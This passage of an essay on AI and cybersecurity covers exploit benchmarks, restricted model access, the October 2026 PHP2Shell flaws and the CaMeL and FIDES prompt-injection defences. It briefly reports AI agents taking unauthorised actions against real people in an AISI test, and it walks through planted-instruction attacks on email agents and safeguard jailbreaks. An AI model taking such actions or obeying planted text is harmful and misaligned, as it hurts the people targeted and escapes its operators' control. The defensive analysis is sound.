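Epoch AI combined about fifteen exploit tests into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Some sceptics had rated the two models equal, partly because they had seen scores from an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored near the maximum on the older tests.

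The evidence on finding flaws is much less clear. At 21 organisations that Epoch AI tracked, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The rise may not reflect a leap in ability, because Anthropic was also giving away up to $100 million in usage at the time, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

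Epoch AI concludes that the practical gain in finding flaws is probably fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws matter. The ability to exploit flaws helps reduce false alarms, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real.

That connection also weakens one reassurance from the 2025 campaign. GTG-1002 had to do a lot of checking because Claude made things up, but a model that can test its own discoveries needs less checking.

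### What experts gain and what novices gain

The people behind the 2025 campaign already knew how to break into networks, and AI let a few of them do work that would otherwise have taken many people. Anthropic wrote that less experienced groups could now potentially mount attacks on this scale, but this campaign is poor evidence for that claim because a well-funded group built the control program and checked the results.

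Defenders had a similar experience with the newer models. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that early users of Mythos and GPT-5.5 said their results depended on people who could direct the models and validate their output.

Measuring how much a model helps beginners requires comparing those who have one with those who don't. AISI's network tests instead measure what a model can do by itself, and AISI did not test how much the Astra models would help a human attacker. The government's summary of AISI's work does report that AI helped non-experts in biology and chemistry succeed at laboratory work that would previously have been out of reach.

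In hacking, beginners probably gain more than experts from advanced models, judging by how the Zero Energy test worked. The instruction is only a goal, so a model that saves an expert days of labour lets a beginner do something that was impossible for them before. AISI still had to supply the set-up, pay for the computing and remove the safeguards, and a beginner might manage none of these. Safeguards are therefore probably most useful against novices, who have the fewest other ways to get what they want.

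### Project Glasswing

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it said it had no plans for a general release. Instead, it gave selected defenders access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they had time to find and repair flaws before attackers had anything comparable. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and says that over 40 more organisations that maintain critical software also got access.

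Anthropic chose the members, but it could not add whomever it wanted. According to The Next Web, for several weeks that spring the White House blocked a proposal to add about 70 organisations. In June, after working with the US government, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and health care providers.

The first list left out a great many people with a good claim to be on it:

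- **Banks.** JPMorgan Chase was the only bank in the first group, according to S&P Global. A vice chair of the US Federal Reserve said that banks of all sizes had expressed concern about access, as GARP, an association of risk managers, reports.
- **European governments.** None had access when euro-area finance ministers met to discuss the model. Anthropic did not attend a European Parliament session on 6 May because of the short notice, which the Dutch member Kim van Sparrentak called "extremely worrying" in Banking Exchange's *EU Presses Anthropic For Access To Mythos As Cyber Concerns Grow*. At the start of June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would be let in.

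Payment Expert (2026) reports that OpenAI saw an opportunity and offered GPT-5.5 to European banks. One company's restraint does not limit access for long if a competitor is willing to sell a similar model.

Other critics thought the fuss was unnecessary. In May, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported a measured reaction among security specialists. A quiet first month could mean the danger was exaggerated or the restriction was working. GPT-5.5 is the better test, and its launch caused no catastrophe, but Epoch AI rates the final version of Mythos Preview as clearly better at writing exploits.

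Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, made a different objection. He urged Anthropic to release the model even if it had to refuse too many requests or pass risky ones to a weaker model, arguing that a company learns much more about a model once the public is using it.

By June, the programme's first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the hard part had become verifying, disclosing and patching them. The company also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need such tools. About 200 organisations had them, at most one in a thousand of that number. The partners' repairs reach many more people, since most partners maintain software that over 100 million people depend on, but the repairs only help where someone installs them.

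### A stronger model with a weaker one behind it

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic did roughly what Barak had suggested and released Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, to everyone. Smaller models called classifiers check requests for high-risk topics such as cybersecurity and biology. When they find one, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 usually answers instead (Fortune, 2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) adds that Anthropic also released the same model, without some of the safeguards, under the name Mythos 5.

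A week earlier, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for such a release. It said the difficulty was making them both strong and precise. Fable 5's design gives up much of the precision, blocking ordinary security work along with attacks. This is workable because a person whom the classifier misjudges still gets an answer from a good model.

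At least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable 5. Up to 50,000 in every million sessions could therefore have involved the weaker model, and nearly all of those users were probably harmless. Dianne Na Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, acknowledged to Fortune that the system would block some benign requests at first.

Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter did not give details of the security concern, but the company understood that the government had learned of a bypass, presumably of the safeguards. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after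 US order* points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

Nationality is a crude way to screen for bad intent. The order shut out ENISA and any foreign hospital in the programme, but it did not exclude American criminals. It would also have done little to stop people like GTG-1002's operators, who were already lying about who they were.

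It was reasonable to worry about a bypass, because by December 2025 AISI had found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested. However, the time its testers needed to find a general jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. Safeguards of this kind make an attack take more effort, but the weaker model behind them limits what an attacker gets only when the classifier works.

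The suspension did not last, and by October Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 to security professionals through a verification programme with three levels of access, each with its own application. This gives more defenders access without opening the model to everyone, but it depends on checking applicants well.

Limiting who may use a model also does not stop it from misbehaving when approved users run it. AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one of its routine tests. It later investigated why Mythos 5 had attempted such an attack.

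### Why the weights have to stay secret

Anthropic could ban GTG-1002's accounts because Claude runs on servers that Anthropic controls. The classifiers, the weaker substitute and the verification programme also depend on that control, so none of these measures applies to a stolen copy of the weights.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report for the American research organisation RAND, identifies 38 ways to steal weights and proposes five levels of security. Each level corresponds to the strongest attacker a company should expect to keep out.

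| Security level | Attackers the company should be able to stop |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Nevo and colleagues thought that no company could reach level 5 at the time, and that getting there would take years and government help. The FBI blamed the Binance theft, and Anthropic the 2025 campaign, on groups that worked for states, so level 3 would not be enough against them. Some of their methods would also work against AI companies, whose engineers could fall for the same fake job interviews that fool engineers at cryptocurrency exchanges.

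Copying a model through its answers, known as distillation, requires no stolen weights, so developers also have to watch for unusual patterns of use.

A model trained by distillation learns from another model's answers, so it cannot learn from answers that model never gives. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found it significantly weaker at hacking than the latest leading models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. If so, a plausible reason is that American developers block many of the answers from which a copy could learn to attack, in which case their safeguards would be slowing down copies as well as users.

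Kimi K3's safeguards did not block attacks. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights later that month. Publishing weights is the simplest way for a capability to spread beyond its developer's control, since nobody has to steal anything. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists real advantages of open weights. Users can run such a model privately, adapt it and rely on it not to change. But the developer can never withdraw it, and users can often undo its training to refuse. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, the model refused only occasionally, and AISI easily overcame those refusals.

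Open models are also cheap. A long attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro, though Opus got further.

One proposed remedy is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that an open model never learns it. AISI found in October that this worked well for protein models, but that later fine-tuning might restore the ability.

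### How much time a restriction buys

AISI found that the best open models in mid-2026 were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Mythos Preview launched in April, so the same delay would put an open equivalent between August and November 2026. AISI warned against this kind of projection, because the recent jump in ability may be harder to copy than earlier gains, and in July Kimi K3 was still well behind. In December, Haigh expected open models comparable to GPT-6 Astra during 2027.

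Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that it no longer mattered much who should have Mythos. That same week, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. Uren inferred that the agencies believed nobody could now keep such abilities in friendly hands.

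He is right that a restriction like Glasswing expires, but it still gives defenders a head start of several months. Whoever gets the open model later can't exploit flaws that owners repaired in that time. The benefit therefore depends on how many flaws defenders repair, not how many they find. A delay of half a year accomplishes much less for abilities that no repair can counter, such as help with making a pathogen.

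### Wide distribution or restricted access

Kurzweil wants the powers of AI spread widely. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the most dangerous systems. It proposes restricting access to them, for instance by offering them only through controlled cloud services, and making developers legally liable for the harm their AI causes. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation.

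Their case depends more on the number of users than on pessimism about people. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million would use a dangerous ability to cause a disaster. A billion users would include about 1,000 such people, while 10,000 users chosen at random would have about a 1% chance of including even one. Real vetting would do better than random selection at excluding careless applicants, but worse at excluding spies, who have a particular reason to apply.

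In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, turned this into a policy for states. They compare advanced AI to nuclear material. Governments would track specialised chips, help protect model weights from theft and require safeguards, so that terrorists and other rogue actors could not obtain the most dangerous abilities.

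Kurzweil's best reply is that somebody has to control access. The events of June 2026 support him, since a letter from one government cut off every customer in the world from two models within hours. Hendrycks and colleagues take this concern seriously, and their list of malicious uses includes a small group using AI to concentrate power. Restricting access increases that danger while reducing the danger from lone attackers, and liability laws do little to restrain a government.

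Access can differ by subject, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. The public could use nearly all of Fable 5, a very strong model, but a few abilities were held back, much as Kurzweil and Joy proposed for the flu genome.

Hacking is the hardest subject to fit into such a scheme, because the people who most need the restricted ability are spread across every organisation that runs software. Help Net Security reports that Haigh advises them to patch within hours instead of days. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains a free program can rarely work at that speed, and neither was likely to be among Glasswing's first members.

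## The October 2026 PHP emergency: repairing flaws before attackers use them

Weeks before Haigh gave that advice, the owners of millions of web servers had tried to do what it recommends. On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let a stranger take over a server without a password. Researchers working with AI had found both, apparently before any attacker did. The case is therefore a fairly favorable test of the "technological immune system" that Kurzweil trusted.

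### Why the repair took ten weeks

PHP gives each visitor's request a limited amount of memory. When a request exceeds the limit, PHP stops processing it and jumps to a clean-up routine. Both flaws come from this jump, as the hosting company OVHcloud explains in its blog post *php2shell*. If the jump happens while PHP is still preparing the request, the routine treats half-finished data as complete. Data from one visitor's request can also survive the clean-up and enter the next request. An attacker who controls this leftover data may be able to make the server run commands, as the overlong query did with fingerd in 1988. Researchers named the pair PHP2Shell after the shell, the program that accepts typed commands.

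Two years earlier, a developer working through the results of a 2024 audit had found signs of the memory problem behind the first flaw, according to @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？* (2026). Nobody could show how attackers could use it, so other repairs went first. Every proposed fix also had drawbacks, such as breaking existing programs, and the security team tried but could not agree on one. The PHP Foundation, which funds work on the language, later called this a "structural failure". The foundation has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security* (2026).

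On 30 July 2026, the security firm Calif began a new audit at the Foundation's request, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Calif reported a working attack 12 days later, on 11 August. OpenAI's own researchers reported the same cause that day, and the Google-owned security company Wiz found both flaws independently. In ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*, the consultant Daniel Card says a person, not the model, decided where to look, building on a similar bug from 2004.

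The flaws were worth repairing even if they were harmless until AI made them exploitable, an argument that Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) notes one could make. Attackers may get a model that can exploit such flaws, since Haigh expects open models stronger than Sol during 2027.

The repair took another 71 days. AI helped check reports and reproduce attacks, and Wiz used Google's Gemini to help verify the patches, according to DonanımHaber's *OpenAI'ın yapay zekâsı, PHP'deki kritik açığın bulunmasına yardımcı oldu*. But people had to agree on a change to the engine that runs every PHP program. The security team was also busy with other reports. From July on, it published 15 vulnerabilities and dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce, @IT says.

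### A secret that many people had to know

Publishing a repair also helps attackers, who can compare the new code with the old to work out the flaw. Developers therefore try to keep a serious flaw secret until everyone can install the repair at once. The PHP project planned to release its repairs at 14:00 UTC on 22 October and sent them in advance to companies that package PHP for others.

News of the flaws leaked at about 15:00 on 20 October, when their catalogue numbers began to circulate online. Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* reports that a consultant who had posted the numbers apologised and said a contact had denied there was an embargo. PHP brought the release forward by a day. That evening Calif published a video of its attack by mistake and deleted it, but copies spread.

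The next morning Chainguard, a company that had received the repair early, published software containing it more than six hours before the agreed time. The Foundation complained that attackers could now study a repair that most users could not yet install, according to Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026). Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said he had consulted other researchers first and told the group immediately afterwards.

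But the attacks began before Chainguard's release. Fastly's *PHP2Shell*, an analysis by a company that filters web traffic, records the first scanning tool named after the flaws at 03:59, nearly four hours earlier. Amazon's decoy servers had recorded an attempt as early as 17 October, and Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) reports that Amazon does not know how that attacker got the details.

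| Step | The PHP case | What AI did | What waited on people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discovery | 30 July to 11 August: 12 days | Helped turn a known weakness into a working attack | Choosing where to look |
| Fix | 11 August to 21 October: 71 days | Helped check reports and patches | Agreeing on a repair that broke as little as possible |
| Release | 23 hours after the first leak | No reported role | Keeping the secret and coordinating suppliers |
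| Installation | More than half of exposed servers unrepaired on 19 November | No reported role | Testing, restarting and replacing old versions |
| The attacker's study | First named tool 8 hours after the video; first confirmed break-in, on a decoy, on 24 October | Wrote and adapted attack code | Making the code work on real targets |

AI shortened discovery and the attacker's study far more than the three steps between them. The security firm Hacktron measured part of this speedup in *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on*. Leading models adapted the attack to a new target in hours, while the open models Hacktron tested failed.

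### Did mass attacks follow?

As far as anyone could tell, attackers had not used the flaws to break in by mid-November, though many had tried. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large part of the web, counted thousands of attempts before the announcement and millions soon after it, according to ITPro's *‘I've not seen anything like this in a long, long time’*. However, Fastly recorded traffic from tools named after the flaws, and senders had labeled about a third of it as defensive.

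By 26 October, a researcher at Perplexity had recorded 35 successful attacks on decoy servers he had set up to be easy targets. SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks had also withdrawn its claim that attackers had used the flaws against a European government agency. Three weeks after the release, ITPro found only a handful of confirmed break-ins.

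In the most serious known campaign, an attacker took control of 24 Palo Alto firewalls and a management server in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. The firewalls' settings pages run on PHP, and some owners had left those pages open to the internet. Hacktron says investigators found signs of AI-assisted tools on the attacker's equipment but no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit.

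Defenders' work only partly explains the quiet month. PHP2Shell depends on how a particular server arranges its memory, so an attack that works on one server usually fails on another. Spreading was easier for the 1988 worm, which had to work on only two makes of computer. @IT's *PHPの重大欠陥「PHP2Shell」 4600万台中2900万台がいまだに脆弱* (2026) says that Kaspersky, a security company, reported that attackers had picked out 240 targets from about 19,000 devices.

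The difficulty can be overcome. Trail of Bits, another security firm, has built an attack that its chief executive says works on standard server settings, but has not released it. The outcome could have been different if someone less careful had the same code.

Beginners using AI mostly caused confusion. Christiaan Beek of the security company Rapid7 told ITPro that many of the published exploits were clearly AI-generated by people who lacked the skill to make them work. This is evidence against the idea that AI models help novices most, at least for attacks that need this much tuning.

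The precautions also disrupted services. Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to consider taking systems offline if they could not repair them at once. London's Metropolitan Police and Dutch government services took sites down, as did Australia's cyber security agency, whose site carried its advice on the flaws. ITPro reports that the French telecoms company Orange suspended access to some of its PHP-based sites.

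### Millions of servers without the repair

Owners updated about 4.3 million PHP services on 22 October and the same number on the 23rd, according to figures from Censys, a company that scans the internet, in Cybernews. At that rate, they would have repaired all the services that report a version number in about ten days:

43.7 million ÷ 4.3 million a day ≈ 10 days

Instead, the pace collapsed. Nearly a week after the release, 32.5 million services were still vulnerable, and in early November the figure was about 29 million. That is roughly half a million repairs a day, which would leave the work unfinished for another two months even if the pace held:

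29 million ÷ 0.5 million a day ≈ 58 days

These counts are rough, because a repaired old version often keeps its old number. OVHcloud wrote its own repairs for eight versions that had no official fix, then tested and reviewed them twice before installing them on its 5,000 servers, which host more than 6 million websites. Its customers did not have to do anything. But more than 60 million services report no version, and nobody knows how many of those are safe.

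About 73% of PHP installations were running unsupported versions. Moving to a supported version can require changes to a website's own code, which takes time. PHP's *News Archive* (2026) shows that the developers made an exception and published minimal repairs for three unsupported versions, but only as source code that users or their suppliers had to build themselves.

Installing the repair also does not protect passwords and access keys that attackers have already stolen. One form of the attack could read them from a server's memory without leaving a program behind, so Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part* argues that many companies ended their response too early. They would also need to replace those credentials, as Salesloft's customers had to do after the Drift theft.

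On 19 November, PHP repaired seven more critical flaws. One of them bypassed the October repair, so everyone who had updated had to update again, as Root.cz's *PHP opravuje sedm kritických chyb, phpAfterShell obchází říjnovou záplatu* explains. The same day, Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026) reported that more than half of the servers exposed in October were still unrepaired.

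### Whom to warn first

OpenAI expects AI to find many more such flaws and has proposed a five-stage plan, described in Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026). Maintainers and researchers first build and test the repair, using leading models to look for ways around it. They then warn a few organisations that need time to prepare, bring in governments, tell more suppliers, and help users after the release. The maintainers decide who is told and when.

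The difficulty is that every warning is also a possible leak. Suppose, for illustration, that each organisation has a 1% chance of letting the secret out. With 50 organisations, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

and with 200 it is 87%. A wider circle protects more people if the secret holds, but makes it less likely to hold. OpenAI has asked maintainers and others how to strike the balance. I would keep the circle to those who, like OVHcloud, can repair millions of sites at once, and plan for a leak anyway.

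OpenAI also asks whether governments or operators who have lost normal access to systems they are responsible for should ever use a flaw to break in and repair them. It imagines a program that constantly scans the whole internet and could alert owners or install repairs itself. This would address the slowest step, but a program that can change any server it finds would be very valuable to an attacker.

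### Proving that a flaw is absent

Formal verification tries to avoid the race by proving that a program has no flaws of a certain kind. Fingerd set aside 512 bytes for a query, and there are 256⁵¹² possible queries of exactly that length, or about 10¹²³³, so nobody could test them all. A proof for a corrected fingerd needs only two cases: a query of up to 512 bytes fits, and the program refuses a longer one. Real software has far more cases, so engineers write the proof in a formal language, and a small program called a proof checker verifies each step.

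This suits language models because the checker rejects a bad step whether a person or a model wrote it. Claude's tendency to invent results, which slowed the spies in 2025, would waste time here but should not get a false proof accepted.

Writing such proofs by hand is slow. It took 20 person-years to prove that seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code, meets its specification. Nearly half of that time went into research and tools that later projects could reuse.

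A proof can also be much narrower. It might show, for example, that one library, a package of ready-made code for other programs to use, cannot cause a memory error on any input up to a set size. It would not cover larger inputs or other mistakes, such as showing one customer's file to another. But memory errors were behind both fingerd and PHP2Shell, so proofs against them would be very useful if they took little work to produce.

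Such a proof could in principle have exposed the PHP flaws, but only if it covered every point at which memory can run out instead of assuming there was always enough. PHP is also far larger than seL4 and has many extensions written by outside programmers. A proved version would protect only the sites that installed it.

### What carries over to AI models

Much of an AI product is ordinary software, which engineers can repair and verify. They could prove, for example, that an assistant's mail program never sends anything outside the company, whatever the model writes.

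Proving that the model itself is safe is harder, because a proof needs an exact statement of what must never happen. For an image classifier, that statement can be that no change to the image smaller than ε may alter the answer. Researchers have proved this for some classifiers, but the proofs don't cover a sticker on a stop sign, which is a much larger change. Nobody has an equally exact version of "never obey a stranger's instruction", because whether the text of an email is a command depends on more than its words.

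The slow steps in repairing AI models also differ from those in repairing PHP. A company that runs a model on its own servers, as Microsoft does with Copilot, avoids the long wait for installation that PHP faced, but its update may only make attacks succeed less often. An attacker then needs to find a new wording rather than an unrepaired server. Models with published weights have both incomplete repairs and old copies that nobody updates.

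## Separating instructions from data: the CaMeL design

Nobody has found a way to make a language model reliably ignore a stranger's instructions, but engineers can build the software around the model so that obeying them achieves little. In March 2025, Debenedetti, Tramèr and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and the Swiss university ETH Zürich, published such a design, called CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"). Its protection comes from ordinary program code, which applies the same rules whatever an email contains.

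### Two models and a checker

CaMeL extends a proposal from 2023, in which Willison suggested splitting an assistant into two language models. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how the newer design adds a program that supervises both:

- The planner is a language model that receives only the user's request and a description of the available tools. It writes a short program to carry out the request, and it never sees an email, file or web page.
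- The reader is another language model, which the program calls when it needs something from outside text, such as a name or an address. The reader has no tools, so it cannot send, delete or buy anything.
- The checker is ordinary software that runs the planner's program one step at a time. For every value, it records where the value came from and who may read it. Before each use of a tool, it compares those records with rules that people wrote in advance.

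These records are the "capabilities" in the name. Willison's original version had no checker. Planted text could not reach the planner, but it could still change what the reader returned. Willison had not noticed this weakness until the CaMeL team described it.

### Sending Bob a document

The team's own example is a user who asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested in the last meeting. The document's name and Bob's address are in the meeting notes. The planner writes a program with five steps:

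1. Find the notes of the last meeting.
2. Have the reader extract the name of the document.
3. Have the reader extract Bob's address.
4. Fetch the document from the user's files.
5. Email it to the address.

Suppose an attacker plants an instruction in the notes telling the assistant to forward the user's whole inbox. The reader may accept the instruction, but it has no tool for sending email. The planner could have added that step to the program, but it never reads the notes, so the inbox isn't forwarded.

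A subtler instruction gives the attacker's address as Bob's. The reader might return that address, and the program would then use it in the last step. The checker's records show that the address came from the notes, which other people can edit, and that only certain people may read the document. If the attacker is not one of them, the checker stops the email or asks the user to approve it.

Some attacks still succeed. The planted text could change the name of the document to send instead of the address, so that Bob receives the wrong file. If Bob is allowed to read that file, a rule about who may read what would not stop the email. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025), a critique from the company SentinelAI, adds that a planted sentence can reappear in a summary and persuade the user to act on it. CaMeL also treats the user's own request as trusted, so it does not protect a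 user who has been tricked by a scammer into pasting in a harmful one.

The record-keeping also has gaps. If a program sets a value to "no" and changes it to "yes" only when the notes mention a merger, a final value of "no" reveals that they don't. The checker still treats that value as unconnected with the notes. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical analysis of such designs, describes this flaw. One leaked yes-or-no answer rarely matters, but an attacker who can trigger many of them could piece together a secret.

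### What the protection costs

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, compared defences on AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks and 949 cases that pair a task with a planted attack. The table gives their results for agents running on GPT-4o. They could not fully reproduce CaMeL's results, so the CaMeL row uses its developers' figures.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
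| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Marking outside text as data | 71.7% | 55.6% | 41.7% |
| Repeating the user's request | 85.5% | 67.3% | 27.8% |
| A detector for planted text | 41.5% | 21.1% | 8.0% |
| Limiting the tools before the agent starts | 73.1% | 56.3% | 6.8% |
| A second model that cleans outside text | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0% |
| CaMeL | 53.6% | 54.5% | 0% |

CaMeL stopped every attack, but when there was no attack, the agent completed about a third fewer tasks than it did without a defence. Under attack, it completed slightly more tasks than the undefended agent, probably because a hijacked agent often fails to complete its assigned task. Most office requests involve no attack, so users' experience would be closer to the first result. By its developers' measurements, CaMeL also used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens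 as an undefended agent.

Later tests by other researchers found similar security, but agents completed fewer tasks and ran more slowly. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested CaMeL on 15 models with public weights, most of them small. CaMeL let through 20 of 13,935 attacks, 17 of them on a single model, compared with 2,322 for undefended agents. Completed tasks fell from 59.4% to 24.9%, and each run used 3.3 times as many tokens. Small models are often poor at writing the program, and one failed to produce a working one in 68% of runs. *AttriGuard* (2026) reports that agents with CaMeL took between ten and a hundred times as long as undefended ones.

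Nguyen and colleagues adapted CaMeL's approach to command-line agents and found no clear fall in successful attacks, though they limit this conclusion to their own adaptation. A likely reason is that a single tool for running commands can do almost anything, so limiting which tools the agent may use does little to restrict what it does.

### Why a fixed plan rules out some tasks

Suppose a user tells the assistant to work through a checklist that a colleague has put in a shared file. The planner can't write the steps because it has no access to the checklist. If the checker let the file determine the actions, anyone able to edit the file could control the assistant. Better software can't remove this conflict, because CaMeL guarantees that outside text doesn't determine the assistant's actions.

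Milder versions of the problem are common, since an agent often learns what to do next only from the result of the last step. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, traced most of CaMeL's lost tasks to this dependence. In some runs, an agent asked for data that did not exist and received data for a different machine or period. The planner had already written the rest of the program, so it ran as though the data were right.

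Stronger planners anticipate more of these situations. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest. If that trend continues, a fixed plan will reduce success rates less as models improve, although CaMeL will still be unable to handle the checklist.

Researchers have since tried to extend the design or make it cheaper:

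- **Agents that operate a screen.** Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the planner write out in advance what to do in each situation the screen might show. An average plan contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker can still influence which branch the program takes, for example with an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice.
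- **Teams of agents.** Peters-Gill and colleagues found that separate CaMeL agents can let an attack through when they work together. One agent copies text from a database into its message to another, which treats the whole message as a request from its user. Their version sends instructions and data separately. On a version of AgentDojo for teams, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and never with the new version.
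- **Checking the whole plan first.** CaMeL applies its rules as each step comes up, so a long job may fail at the end. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, check every path through the program before it starts. One of their rules is that nobody may disconnect a computer from the network without the incident team's approval. If any path breaks a rule, the planner gets that path back and rewrites the program. The method deliberately overestimates what loops might do, so it also rejects some safe plans.
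- **Small models.** Xu and colleagues no longer ask the model to write a program. In CapLite, it lists the actions that will change anything before it reads outside text, and every recipient or amount must appear in the user's own request. No attack succeeded in 13,935 attempts, and CapLite used fewer tokens than an undefended agent. It completed only 28.1% of ordinary tasks, though. It would also have to ask the user about Bob's address, which is only in the notes.

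### Tracking labels in Microsoft's software

CaMeL seems to have remained a research project. SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta*, an article sponsored by the security company Sophos, reported in 2026 that no production-grade version existed. The closest available software is probably FIDES, which Microsoft released on 20 May 2026 as an experimental part of its toolkit for building agents. Like CaMeL, FIDES labels data by origin and by who may see it, but it lets the model choose its next step as it goes. Its research paper, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), reports only a modest loss of ability.

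Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sorts bug reports on a public website. An outsider files a report with a hidden instruction to post the contents of a private file. If the model obeys and opens the file, FIDES labels the session private from then on. The tool for posting comments accepts only public material, so the software blocks the post or asks a person.

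The same labels can prevent honest mistakes. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an assistant to answer his email. Priya has sent him a preview of the sales figures, and Marco, who is not supposed to have them yet, has asked about them. A reply that draws on both emails may go only to people who could read both:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The assistant therefore can't send the reply to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco in, it could.

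GitHub's command-line version of Copilot also has an experimental option of this kind, but it covers only some tools. Microsoft's toolkit has a worrying default. If a developer forgets to label a data source, FIDES treats its data as trusted and public, so one oversight can allow an attack the labels are meant to block. The opposite default would be safer but would interrupt users more. Labels can also be too strict, because one untrusted email makes the rest of the session untrusted unless the developer removes it.

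### Comparison with other defences

| Defence | What it guarantees | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training the model to ignore planted text | Nothing, but attacks succeed less often | The developer's time and computing |
| Filtering outside text | Nothing, but it catches many attacks | False alarms and lost information |
| Asking the user to confirm | No unapproved action, if the person really checks | Time and attention |
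| Least permissions | A hijacked agent can't do what its permissions exclude | Tasks that need wider permissions |
| Rule of Two | A hijacked agent lacks at least one thing needed for the worst attacks | Approvals, or a narrower agent |
| Labels, as in FIDES | Labelled data can't reach a tool whose rules exclude it | Labelling every source, and some blocked work |
| CaMeL | Outside text can't add a step, and the rules apply to every value the checker tracks | Many lost tasks and about three times the tokens |

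Training interferes least with ordinary work. It was also the only defence that measurably helped in Nguyen and colleagues' follow-up test with command-line agents. But Tramèr, who helped design CaMeL, says in Schmidt Sciences' *How to Stop an AI Agent From Being Fooled* that models are still "very, very far from being reliable" at telling instructions from data. Companies that rent a closed model also usually can't retrain it.

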